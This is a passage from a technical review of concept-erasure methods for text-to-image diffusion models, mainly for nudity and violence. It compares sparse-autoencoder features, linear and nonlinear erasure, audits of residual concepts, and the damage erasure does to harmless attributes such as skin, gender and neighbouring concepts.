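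Xu and colleagues' result is stronger evidence for a natural "nudity" direction than SAEmnesia, in which Cassano and colleagues rewarded the autoencoder for representing each concept with one feature. Xu and colleagues trained their autoencoder without nudity labels and used labels only to choose among its features afterward. Still, 35 nude images from 20 scenes can't represent every form of nudity, and a search for the single best feature would not reveal whether other features respond to nude men or to sculptures.

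### From detecting to removing

Xu and colleagues did not try to remove nudity with feature 4867, and their experiments on styles suggest that this might not work. For each style, they similarly chose the feature that responded most specifically to it. In SANA-Sprint, suppressing the chosen feature stopped a classifier from recognising Van Gogh's style in 100% of images, but neon-line drawings in only 2.5%. In Nitro-1-PixArt, another generator, the figures were 52.5% for Van Gogh and 90.0% for neon-line drawings. A feature that responds specifically to a concept may therefore have a large effect or almost no effect on whether the model draws that concept.

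He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, did test removal. They trained an autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 100 pairs of prompts with matching style words, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They kept the autoencoder features that were active for the nude prompts and never for their counterparts, and ranked these features by how often and how strongly they activated. To erase nudity, they subtracted a fixed amount of the top feature's direction from the prompt's embedding.

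Subtracting one feature cut NudeNet detections on I2P from 646 to 25. Subtracting the top 10 left 23, and the top 20 left 17. The improvement from 25 to 17 came entirely from body parts such as feet, bellies and armpits, whose count fell from 18 to 9. Detections of chests, genitals and buttocks did not fall, with 7 for one feature, 10 for ten and 8 for twenty. As in the test by Kim and Ghadiyaram, the autoencoder's training data included I2P prompts, so the absolute counts may make the method look more effective than it is, but this should affect the comparison between one and twenty features less.

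A single feature worked less well for violence than for nudity. It reduced the share of nude images from 17.8% to 1.5%, but the share of violent images only from 40.1% to 17.7%. Cai and colleagues' prototypes reduced the share of violent images from the same 40.1% to 5.8%. This is consistent with violence being a broader concept than nudity, but a simpler explanation is that the violence feature may well represent blood. He and colleagues defined violence by the words "violence, blood, bleeding", and their sample pairs all add blood to a scene, such as a bleeding warrior or bloody bandages. Removing a blood feature would do little about violence without blood, such as some riots.

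A concept can be removed without steering along a direction. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses the autoencoder's features only to find the image patches that contain a concept, then overwrites each of those patches, and its neighbours, with a patch from elsewhere in the same picture. For nudity, this left 21 detections, compared with 18 when SAeUron steered along its features and 743 with no edit. For objects, an automated judge found visible artifacts in 16.3% of images after overwriting, compared with 57.0% after steering. Overwriting a patch discards its whole vector, including every direction in it, so the method would work equally well for a concept with one dimension or fifty. The nudity result does confirm that a few features can locate nudity, as feature 4867 also shows.

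### Nudity, "sexual" and "unsafe"

The disagreement between one and 16 is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues included swimwear as a difficult example of non-nudity, while Cai and colleagues want to suppress bikinis and lingerie and have prototypes for them. A detector that perfectly fit one definition would therefore misclassify some swimwear under the other.

Measurements also reflect the gap between the categories. On the "sexual" prompts in I2P, He and colleagues report nudity in 17.8% of the images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Cai and colleagues report that Q16 flagged 54.5% for the same model and category. The detectors have different thresholds, and Q16 detects disturbing content in general, but a threefold difference suggests that much of what counts as a failure under "sexual" isn't nudity.

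The boundaries of nudity are also unclear. He and colleagues define it by nine terms: "naked, nude, bare, exposed, stripped, topless, male genitalia, penis, buttocks". *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses the same nine. The list includes male genitals but not female ones, and "bare" and "exposed" can also describe walls and wires. In one example from the 2026 paper, an automated judge rates a white statue of a nude woman as a violation of a policy on "nudity and sexual content". He and colleagues also treat a naked statue in a museum as an example of nudity. Someone who wants to block pornography but keep historical art would not count the statue as an example, and that would change the direction computed from the prompts. Similarly, Xu and colleagues count bare limbs as harmless, while NudeNet totals often include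 feet and armpits. A later section discusses how far a model can separate nudity from skin and body shape.

"Unsafe" is a broader category still, and it is defined mostly by policy, so its parts need not look alike. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" describe graffiti and paint. Some of those for "harassment" describe smiles and laughter, and "shocking" includes beachwear and pin-ups, which overlap with "sexual". To find out whether nudity is more uniform, researchers could test feature 4867 separately on nude women, nude men, statues and paintings, with clothed versions of each. If the feature failed on one of these groups, that form of nudity would need another direction.

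## What remains after one direction is removed, and does removing more help?

Suppose that a concept has two forms, which a model represents at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that neutral content sits at (0, 0). The average of the two forms is (0.5, 0.5), so the steering vector points along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction moves the points as follows:

| | Before | After | Distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
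| First form | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 |
| Second form | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| Neutral | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Neutral content now lies exactly halfway between the two forms. A linear probe that scores one form above neutral content scores the other below neutral content by the same amount, so no threshold can put both forms on one side and neutral content on the other. The probe can still pick out one form at a time. Both forms keep 71% of their distance from neutral content and remain as far apart as before. A nonlinear test that measures the distance from (0, 0) would detect the whole concept without error.

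The more forms a concept has, the less this projection removes from each. With k perpendicular forms of equal length, each loses only 1/k of its squared length, which is half for two forms and a tenth for ten. In the example, also projecting out (1, −1) moves all three points to (0, 0), so removing two directions is enough. A real concept can survive removal for other reasons, and then removing more directions may not help, or may help only by damaging everything else.

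### What nonlinear probes recover

LEACE, a linear erasure method from 2023, does to real data roughly what the projection did in the example. For a yes-or-no label, it needs to remove only one dimension, because the two group averages differ along a single direction. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can achieve a lower squared error than one that ignores its input. This guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers.

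Two 2026 studies measured how much of a concept such classifiers still detect after removal. Both worked mainly with text representations from language models, so their numbers don't apply directly to image generators.

In *MANCE* (2026), Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar erased gender, safety and sycophancy from the middle layer of 13 language models, giving 39 model-concept pairs. After each erasure, they trained a new small neural network to recover the label and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. They counted only edits that lowered accuracy on a second concept, such as a person's profession, by at most three percentage points.

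| Method | Directions removed | Points above guessing | Combinations at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 1 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 1 per round | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | up to 3 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| MANCE++ | differs by input | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

CovMatch compares how examples with and without the concept vary. It removes the two leading eigenvectors of Σ₊ − Σ₋, where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the examples with and without the concept, respectively. In the two-form example, the concept still varies along (1, −1) after the first projection and neutral content doesn't vary at all, so CovMatch would find the direction that the first projection missed.

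INLP trains a linear classifier, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats. It can remove many directions this way, but it left more of the concept than LEACE and CovMatch, which removed at most three. Which directions are removed evidently matters more than how many.

Removing even three well-chosen directions left 8.9 points. MANCE++ starts from those three, then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation a small step away from whatever the probe detects. Each representation moves in its own direction, so the success of MANCE++ doesn't correspond to any fixed number of dimensions. The averages also hide large differences between concepts. Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy, so most of the 18.6 points come from gender and safety.

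Avitan and colleagues repeated the test on CLIP's vectors for photographs of faces, with 40 attributes such as lipstick or a beard. LEACE, INLP and one other method left 4 to 7 points, less than in the language models. With 300 test images per attribute, a few points for any single attribute could be due to chance. The vectors also come from CLIP's last layer, which may represent faces differently from the layers inside a diffusion model.

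Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, looked for an erasure that no test can undo, linear or not. They train an encoder to turn each representation x into a new vector z, and a decoder d to rebuild x from z and the concept's label c. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, c)

where HSIC measures any kind of statistical dependence between z and c, including nonlinear dependence. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z has no need to contain it. Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and z is fully independent of c, no classifier can recover the label from z, and z keeps everything else.

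The proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the content, which is rarely true. On short biographies encoded by the language model BERT, the method lowered the accuracy of a gender classifier to about 56%, roughly chance, while a profession classifier still reached about 74%. With a Llama model, gender accuracy stayed at about 63%. Some professions have far more women than men, so no method can remove all the information about gender from a vector while keeping all the information about profession.

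The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a nonlinear probe can read. To find out whether an image generator does use it, researchers have to look at the images it produces.

### Audits of edited image models

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) applied seven erasure methods to ten objects and three artists' styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It tested the edited models with ordinary prompts and with visual context, such as a partly finished picture of the concept. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, followed by the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

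| | Prompt only | With visual context | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD, denoiser | 1.0% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

RECE repeats a UCE-style edit on additional word vectors that still produce the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then applies the opposite weight change to the original. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to predict the concept badly.

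With visual context, the unedited model produced recognisable pictures in 78.0% of cases, so UCE had removed surprisingly little by this measure. The classifier may partly respond to the context itself, since a partly finished picture already contains some of the concept. But the last two rows show that context alone isn't enough to produce a recognisable result.

Lu and colleagues distinguish between methods that make a model avoid a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it. The table fits this distinction, though the boundary isn't sharp. For example, the task-vector method resisted most of the tests, but when the researchers hid part of *The Starry Night*, the edited model still filled the gap with something recognisable. The three methods that best kept a concept from returning when the model was given a partly finished picture also did the most damage to unrelated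 concepts.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often models still generate nudity from ordinary explicit prompts, with no search for special inputs. It used NudeNet to check 1,500 images per model.

| | Images with nudity | Estimated barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.2% | about 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5% | near 0 |
| UCE | 16.4% | 3.9 |
| ESD | 9.8% | 75.5 |
| RECE | 1.4% | 224.5 |

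The barrier is an estimate of how strongly one must disturb the generation process to make the concept reappear. In theory it equals −log P, where P is the probability that the model produces the concept by itself, so a probability of 16.4% would give 1.8 and 1.4% would give 4.3. The estimates are far from these values, and Zhu uses them only to rank models. In all 18 comparisons between two edits of the same concept, the edit with the higher barrier produced the concept less often.

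Leak rates depend on the prompts and the detector. Safe Latent Diffusion, which pushes the noise prediction away from a description of unsafe content without changing the weights, let nudity through in only 14.1% of images for the sexual prompts in I2P. A third detector flagged between 29% and 99% of images where NudeNet flagged between 0.8% and 18%, although the methods ranked in the same order under both.

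Neither audit shows that removing one direction is too little, because none of these methods simply removes one direction. UCE redirects word vectors in many weight matrices at once, and ESD and gradient ascent retrain large parts of the network. Safe Latent Diffusion comes closest, since it pushes along a single vector at each step, but that vector changes with the image and the push may just be too weak. The audits do count against the assumption that changing more directions is enough to remove a concept, because the concept may remain even after retraining, which can change a great many directions.

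### Four explanations for what remains

One possibility is that the concept has more dimensions at the edited layer than the edit removed, as in the two-form example.

The estimated direction may also be slightly wrong. If its cosine similarity with the true direction is 0.9, projecting it out leaves √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 44% of the concept's length, even if the concept is one-dimensional. These errors can be large. In the comparison by Moon and colleagues, a classifier built on activations recognised about five times as many new prompts for a concept as one built on text embeddings, although both started from the same six prompts.

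A concept may also survive an edit that works where it is applied, because the concept can reach the image by another route. Edits to the keys and values of cross-attention change only what the text contributes. The denoiser's other layers still pass information between parts of the image, and the latent carries information from one step to the next. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *HOSE* that violence partly survives their cross-attention edit through these other routes. They also suggest that violence has no fixed visual cues and is spread over several subspaces, which would explain its survival by the concept's dimensionality. Their tests don't distinguish between the two explanations.

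The last explanation is that the concept is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose the concept is present when two coordinates have the same sign, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so there is no difference in means to project out, and LEACE would leave the data unchanged. Deleting the first coordinate would remove the concept, along with anything else that coordinate encodes.

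These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them by training new probes at the edited layer and then trying a further edit:

| Explanation | What probes should find at the edited layer | What should remove the rest |
|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | Residues that point in different directions for different forms | More directions, estimated from varied prompt pairs |
| Badly estimated direction | The same residue for every form, which a linear probe detects on new prompts | A better estimate, with no additional directions |
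| Another route | Nothing, although the pictures still show the concept | Edits to other layers |
| Nonlinear encoding | A signal that depends on a combination of coordinates | An edit that adapts to each input |

A nonlinear probe can succeed where a linear one fails in both the two-form example and the matching-signs example, so that result doesn't distinguish them. They differ in what else is lost when more directions are removed. In the two-form example, removing a second direction eliminates the concept and otherwise loses only the differences between its forms. In the matching-signs example, removing any direction that helps also removes harmless information.

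Several explanations can be true of the same model. The results for UCE with visual context suggest another route, since UCE edits only the part of the network that processes the text. A repair experiment by Zhu suggests that some directions were missed or badly estimated. Zhu used the audit to find directions along which nudity returned in a model edited with UCE, then projected them out with a fixed linear edit. Nudity fell from 16.2% of images to none in 1,500, which puts the true rate below about 0.2%. If the leftover nudity had depended mainly on a nonlinear encoding, a fixed linear edit would probably not have worked so well.

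### What the subspace in a subspace method contains

Several erasure methods remove or use a whole subspace, but that subspace may describe the target, a long list of targets, or the content to keep, so using one isn't necessarily a test of whether more directions help.

CURE weights the directions in its text-embedding subspace by their singular values, then projects them out of the cross-attention weights. In tests by Moon and colleagues, it left more of the target concept in every category than UCE did, although UCE only redirects words. Removing a subspace works no better than redirecting a word if the subspace misses the directions that the model uses.

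A newer method by the group behind CURE treats shared content differently. Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, build the target's subspace from three to five short templates, such as "painting of" followed by the concept. They build a second subspace from the empty prompt, which stands for everything the model should keep. If P_e and P_p are the projections onto the two, the part they have in common is

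P_both = 2P_e(P_e + P_p)⁺P_p

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The method removes P_e − P_both, so the shared directions stay in place.

The formula protects only directions that lie entirely in both subspaces. In the earlier example, the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the retained direction is (1, 0). The two lines meet only at (0, 0), so P_both is zero and the method removes the whole target direction, although it overlaps considerably with the retained one. CASE would leave 36% of the target. Exact overlap is plausible for features that every prompt contains, but similar concepts usually overlap only partly.

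For unsafe content, Das Biswas and colleagues use the target prompt "violence, nudity, harm", so one small subspace has to cover three broad concepts. On a benchmark of harmful prompts for the video generator CogVideoX, their method lowered the share of unsafe videos from 80.1% to 36.5% for violence and from 75.8% to 39.3% for sexual content. With SAFREE, which also removes a subspace, the share was 59.0% for violence but only 30.3% for sexual content. At least 30% of the videos were still unsafe in each of these tests, so neither subspace can have captured everything that produces unsafe content.

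*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* describes a method that multiplies the key and value weights by a rotation. The rotation keeps every vector's length and turns the target toward something else, so strictly it removes no directions. For a single concept, the method aligns the target's vector with a replacement, such as a more general concept. For many concepts, it treats all the targets as one subspace. In a test with 100 celebrities, a detector recognised 7.6% of them when each target was aligned separately and 3.4% with the subspace version. Recognition of 100 other celebrities was also better with the subspace version, at 94.4% compared with 91.4%.

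The subspace version removed more and damaged less, so additional disturbance can't explain its advantage. But its subspace spans 100 different people. Aligning each person separately creates conflicting constraints, which the subspace relaxes. The result is useful for erasing a long list of names, but it doesn't show whether one person needs several directions.

### Two methods that share a formula

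In HOSE and in the method by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, the subspaces describe content to keep. Let d be the difference between the target's word vector and the vector for a safe replacement, and let P project onto the directions that the preserved content doesn't use. For one target, both methods change a weight matrix W by essentially

ΔW = −Wd(Pd)ᵀ / ‖Pd‖²

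This matrix has rank one. It has no effect on preserved content, which P maps to zero. It maps d to −Wd, because the dot product of Pd and d equals ‖Pd‖². The edited layer therefore produces the same output for the target and its replacement.

Zhang and colleagues tested their version on ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The edit reduced the share of images in which a classifier recognised the object from 85.9% to 0.8%, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Average accuracy on the other nine objects fell by only 2.4 points. On FLUX, recognition fell from 90.6% to 1.0%. For five artists' styles in Stable Diffusion, it fell from 79.5% to 11.7%, with rates after the edit ranging from 3.0% for Rembrandt to 26.0% for Picasso.

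One vector per target was thus almost enough for an object named in the prompt. As with other edits that redirect a word, this is weak evidence about how many dimensions the object's appearance has. The higher figures for styles do not by themselves show that styles need more directions, because the formula redirects the chosen vector exactly for any concept. Any remaining style must enter through the replacement, which may still contain some of it, or through vectors that differ from the chosen one.

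Zhang and colleagues found that harmless concepts changed slightly even though the formula should have protected them completely. They explain that the text encoder mixes a word's position and neighbours into its vector, so the vectors in a real prompt never exactly match those used to calculate the edit. The same mixing would leave part of a target concept in place, because the direction being removed would be badly estimated.

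HOSE comes closest to a sweep over the number of directions. Wei and colleagues find the main directions in the embeddings of everyday captions and let the edit use only those in which the captions vary little. A strict threshold on this variation allows few directions, and a loose one allows many. Their standard version uses strict thresholds in the early layers, which handle layout and texture, and a loose one in most of the later layers. The table shows the number of exposed body parts on I2P prompts.

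| Directions open to the edit | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 560 | 32.57 | 26.38 |
| Few | 178 | 31.26 | 26.20 |
| Few in early layers, many in later ones | 116 | 34.87 | 26.12 |
| Many | 54 | 40.28 | 25.25 |

The table shows less nudity when more directions are open, but this probably isn't evidence that nudity has many dimensions. In the formula, opening more directions changes P but not the rank of ΔW, which depends only on how many target vectors the edit redirects. Even the strictest version cancels d exactly, as long as Pd isn't zero.

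The gain must therefore come from phrasings other than the one the edit used. As P covers more of the space, Pd moves closer to d, and the edit responds more strongly to word vectors that resemble the target. It also begins to respond to ordinary captions, because captions vary along the added directions. This would explain why FID rises from 31.26 to 40.28 while detections fall. The sweep measures how far one edit generalises and how much damage it does.

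### Why removing more nearly always helps

Erasure tends to improve as researchers remove more directions, and this would happen even if every concept had only one. Suppose a concept is one-dimensional, but noisy prompt pairs make the researcher's estimates of its direction inexact. Say the true direction has components of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.17 along the first three estimated directions. Removing the first leaves 19% of the concept's squared length, removing two leaves 3%, and removing all three leaves almost nothing. The researcher might conclude that the concept has three dimensions, when the extra removals were needed only because the first estimate was inexact.

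Removing more directions also removes more of everything else, until at the extreme the model can't draw anything in particular. In the test with 100 celebrities, an edit with RECE damaged the model so badly that it could hardly draw any celebrity. The detector recognised none of the erased celebrities, but recognition of the others also fell from 97.5% to 21.8%, and the CLIP score on everyday captions dropped by half.

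A control edit can help separate the two effects. In the repair experiment, Zhu compared removing the directions from the audit with removing the same number of random ones. Removing the random directions failed to repair the model, so the repair depended on which directions were removed. The same repair approach cut the leak for churches in a model edited with RECE to less than a third.

Removing an equal number of random directions is still a lenient control. Ten random directions in a 768-dimensional space contain only about 1.3% of a vector's squared length on average, so removing them hardly disturbs the model. Ten directions that matter for pictures contain far more, whether or not they relate to nudity. A stricter control would take the same number of directions from unrelated prompt pairs, such as scenes with and without an umbrella, and adjust the strength of both edits until they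 damage harmless images equally. If removing the nudity directions then reduces nudity much more than removing the umbrella directions does, the effect is specific to nudity.

Even that control can't show that several directions are better than one. To test that, the researcher has to subtract more than the projection along a single direction, until the edit does as much damage as removing several. In the two-form example, subtracting twice the projection along (1, 1) sends (1, 0) to (0, −1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Both forms end up as far from neutral content as they started, so subtracting more along the average direction doesn't help, whereas also projecting out (1, −1) removes both forms completely.

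A badly estimated single direction would fail in a similar way, because a stronger edit along the wrong direction still leaves the part of the concept that lies outside it. The researcher should therefore first re-estimate the direction from new prompt pairs. A second direction belongs to the concept only if different forms of the concept still leave residues that point in different directions after re-estimation, and if removing those residues stops the model from generating the corresponding pictures.

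## Can an unsafe direction be separated from skin, body shape and other harmless attributes?

An edit that removes a direction also weakens every harmless attribute that overlaps with it. Let u be the unit direction that the edit projects out, and let h be the unit direction of a harmless attribute, such as bare skin. If their cosine similarity is c, the part of h along u has length c, so the projection removes a fraction c² of h's squared length. With c = 0.4, that fraction is 16%, and h shrinks from length 1 to √0.84 ≈ 0.92. This 8% loss might be hard to notice in a picture.

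The losses add up when the edit removes several directions. If it removes three perpendicular ones, and h has cosines of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 with them, the attribute loses 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 50% of its squared length and keeps only 71% of its length. Chance overlap would remove far less, so the subspace must contain much of what makes up the attribute.

A subspace estimated from prompt pairs can easily include harmless attributes that appear alongside the unsafe one. Suppose three coordinates represent nudity, bare skin and a bedroom, and three prompt pairs differ by (4, 3, 0), (4, 0, 3) and (4, 0, 0). These differences have rank three, but only the first coordinate represents nudity. Removing that coordinate is enough to eliminate nudity, while removing all three also deletes bare skin from beach photographs and bedrooms from pictures of furniture.

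Skin is harder to separate from nudity than a bedroom is, because every nude picture shows a lot of it. How much skin ends up in the direction depends on what the researcher compares nudity with. In this example, each picture has one number for nudity and one for visible skin:

| | Before | After removing "nude minus clothed" | After removing "nude minus swimwear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed | (0, 1) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (−0.3, 0.9) |
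| Swimwear | (0, 4) | (−1.92, 1.44) | (−1.2, 3.6) |
| Nude | (3, 5) | (−0.48, 0.36) | (−1.2, 3.6) |

The difference between nude and clothed is (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.8 with skin. Projecting out this difference moves the nude picture to the same point as the clothed one, but it reduces the skin in the swimwear picture by 64%. The difference between nude and swimwear is (3, 1). Projecting out that difference moves the nude picture to the same point as the swimwear picture and reduces the skin in the swimwear picture by only 10%. Many nudity pairs set "a naked woman" against "a woman", who is usually clothed, so they give a direction more like (3, 4).

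### What the models associate with nudity

Training data also associate nudity with harmless attributes such as nationality. *Safe Latent Diffusion* measured this in 2022 with prompts such as "japanese body" for 50 countries, using 100 images per country. In unedited Stable Diffusion, NudeNet found nudity in over 75% of the images for Japan, compared with an average of 35%. Among the 100 training images closest to "japanese body" in CLIP's space, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries.

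Steering away from unsafe content lowered the rate to 12.0% for Japan and 9.25% on average. Countries with high rates before the edit still tended to have high rates afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The word "Japanese" evidently has a component along whatever produces nudity in this model, so removing nudity could also weaken other things the word conveys, though counts of nude images can't show whether it did.

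Stronger edits also covered more skin, even after the nudity was gone. At the medium setting, a nude figure tended to end up in a bikini, and at the stronger settings, in something more like a dress.

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) examined ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion. A classifier flagged 69.4% of the images generated from prompts about nude women but only 30.6% of those from prompts about nude men, and the models often cropped the men at the waist. An automated race classifier labelled 41.1% of the people in nude and sexual images as White and 7.9% as Black, compared with 12.4% as Black across all the images. Most of the nude figures were athletic.

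A direction averaged from such pictures would describe athletic, light-skinned women best. It might work less well on men or people with dark skin, and it might contain some of the direction for "woman". If a model draws a woman for "a naked person" and a man for "a person", the difference between the two pictures includes gender, even though neither prompt mentions it. Similarly, FouRA's age sliders also changed gender and race at high strength.

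Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they describe older models, and Schneider and Hagendorff tested no erasure methods. The studies show which attributes a nudity direction could easily pick up, but not which ones an edit removes.

### Tests of edited models are few

Few studies test whether an edited model can still draw swimwear, medical images and art nudes, or whether it treats all skin tones and body shapes alike. Most of the evidence concerns whether the model can still draw a person at all.

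An unsafe direction often can't be separated from harmless attributes. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) erased nudity with several methods and then used the prompt "a person". Models edited with three of the methods, AdvUnlearn, AGE and STEREO, often failed to generate a person. The same difficulty may explain CASE's lower score for similar concepts after its nudity edit.

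Kim and colleagues measure this loss automatically by generating images of people and counting how often CLIP matches them to "person" rather than to any of 80 unrelated object names. The score has a correlation of 0.905 with human counts. But an image passes as long as "person" is the best match, so an edit could make everyone thinner or paler without lowering the score.

The erasure method ReCARE protects a list of harmless words that tend to go with nudity. It starts from the words that CLIP associates with nude images and measures how far each one lies from the line through "nudity". For vectors of length one, this distance is √(1 − c²), so it depends only on c, the cosine between the word and "nudity". ReCARE treats words that are too close as harmful and words that are too far away as irrelevant. A further filter drops words such as "stripped", but also "body". Both words overlap with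 nudity in this geometry, but the overlap doesn't determine which of them is harmless, so a person has to decide.

Other tests cover parts of the problem. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) also checks whether "a person" survives the removal of "a nude person". *EMMA* (2025) includes a bias score for gender and ethnicity in edited models. It compares neutral prompts with different groups, so it can detect a shift in whom the model draws by default, but not whether the model still draws everyone's skin correctly. Erasure can also move an attribute to another object. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), edited models showed an attribute less often on the erased object but much more often on an object that should have stayed the same.

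*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* makes the most direct attempt to separate kinds of bodies. Its method, SAEParate, treats "naked woman" and "naked man" as separate targets, and their autoencoder features form separate groups in a two-dimensional plot. The features also separate both targets from everyday captions, but that is an easy comparison because most everyday captions have nothing to do with bodies. A comparison with clothed men and women in the same poses would better test whether the features represent nudity or gender.

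NudeNet, the usual nudity detector, makes this separation harder to measure. *VisualErase* (2026) lists male torsos, fully covered people, armour and puppets among the things that can set it off. The paper therefore counts an image as nudity only when explicit anatomy is recognisable, not for skin, body shape or swimwear alone. If researchers tune an edit to minimise NudeNet detections, they may reward it for removing harmless skin.

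Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose taking the share of genital detections that an edit removes and subtracting the share of detections it removes for other body parts. A high value means that the edit mainly affects its target. Even a perfect edit would remove some detections of other body parts, because dressing a nude figure also hides its belly.

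### A lower limit on the damage

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that overlap forces any thorough erasure to do some damage. (This is a different group from the one behind Concept Algebra.) They represent a concept as a region of activations instead of a direction. For each prompt, they run Stable Diffusion 1.4 to step 25 of 50 and average the output of a cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoiser over all image positions. The region for "horse" contains the vectors from all prompts that produce a horse, plus everything within a distance ρ of them. The entanglement coefficient is the share of this region that other concepts also occupy:

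κ = vol(target's region ∩ all other regions) / vol(target's region)

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They use the same 50 prompts for every concept, changing only the concept's name. They start with ten related concepts and keep as neighbours those whose average vector is close to the target's. They set ρ to the median distance between pairs of the target's vectors. The estimate κ̂ is the share of the target's vectors that have a neighbour's vector within ρ.

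κ̂ is 0.81 for "horse" and 0.89 for "dog", the highest of the five main targets. The neighbour "mare" alone covers 78% of the horse vectors, adding "pony" raises this to 81%, and five more neighbours add nothing. For "castle", six neighbours, such as "fortress" and "palace", cover between 5% and 12% each and only 27% together.

The theorem gives a minimum for the damage:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here γ is the average distance the edit moves the activations of harmless prompts, and ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. L is an upper bound on how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activation moves.

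The proof starts with a prompt that always produced a horse and now does so with probability at most ε. By the definition of L, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. The proof then assumes that everything in the horse region moves at least this far, including harmless prompts that land there, and that harmless prompts land in the overlap with probability at least κ. Multiplying this minimum distance by κ gives the lower limit on average damage. With the measured L of 0.174 and ε = 0.05, the required movement is about 5.5, so the minimum average damage is 4.9 for "dog" and 1.5 for "castle".

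The last assumption is hard to accept as it stands, because κ is a share of the target's region, not a share of harmless prompts. For "dog", the assumption would mean that 89% of all harmless prompts, including those for teapots and volcanoes, land in the dog region. The assumption is more plausible if "harmless" covers only the target's close neighbours.

The second step can fail too, because regions can overlap heavily and still be easy to separate. Suppose nude pictures lie at (1, x) and swimwear pictures at (0, x), with x spread evenly from 0 to 10. The median distance between two nude pictures is about 3, and every nude picture is only 1 away from a swimwear picture, so κ̂ would be 1 using straight-line distance. Yet setting the first number to zero moves every nude picture onto a swimwear picture without moving any swimwear pictures.

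The example also shows that κ measures overlap, not dimension. Nude and swimwear pictures differ along a single direction here, yet κ̂ has its highest possible value. A concept with fifty directions that it shares with no other concept would have a κ of zero. Heavy damage to neighbouring concepts therefore doesn't show that a concept has many dimensions.

Existing edits seem to move neighbouring concepts along with the target, even if this isn't inevitable. Wang and colleagues measured this for six methods that erased "horse". With TRUST, which retrains selected parts of the network, activations moved by 15.8 on average for horses, 8.8 for neighbours such as donkeys, and 3.1 for castles and cars. In all six methods, neighbours moved farther than unrelated concepts.

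### Thirteen methods, dogs and castles

The main experiment applied thirteen erasure methods to "dog", "bear", "horse", "cat" and "castle". The table gives averages for six of the methods. SEOT adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation, and STEREO retrains the model to suppress a subspace spanned by several word vectors for the target concept. The last column compares how often CLIP recognises the neighbours before and after erasure.

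| | Target absent when the prompt names it | Target present when the prompt doesn't name it | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method averaged both more than 90% on the first measure and more than 80% on the last. SEOT preserved most neighbours, but the target still appeared in a quarter of the images whose prompts didn't name it. STEREO removed nearly everything, including 82% of the neighbours. Much of that damage was avoidable, since Safe Latent Diffusion removed the targets about as thoroughly and preserved more than three times as many neighbours.

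The trade-off was milder for castles than for dogs. Each cell gives the share of images without the target, followed by the share of neighbours preserved:

| | Dog (κ̂ = 0.89) | Castle (κ̂ = 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| SEOT | 68.0% / 84.2% | 98.0% / 98.2% |
| ESD | 75.0% / 93.5% | 88.0% / 83.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.0% / 63.1% | 100% / 83.1% |
| STEREO | 100% / 1.8% | 100% / 32.0% |

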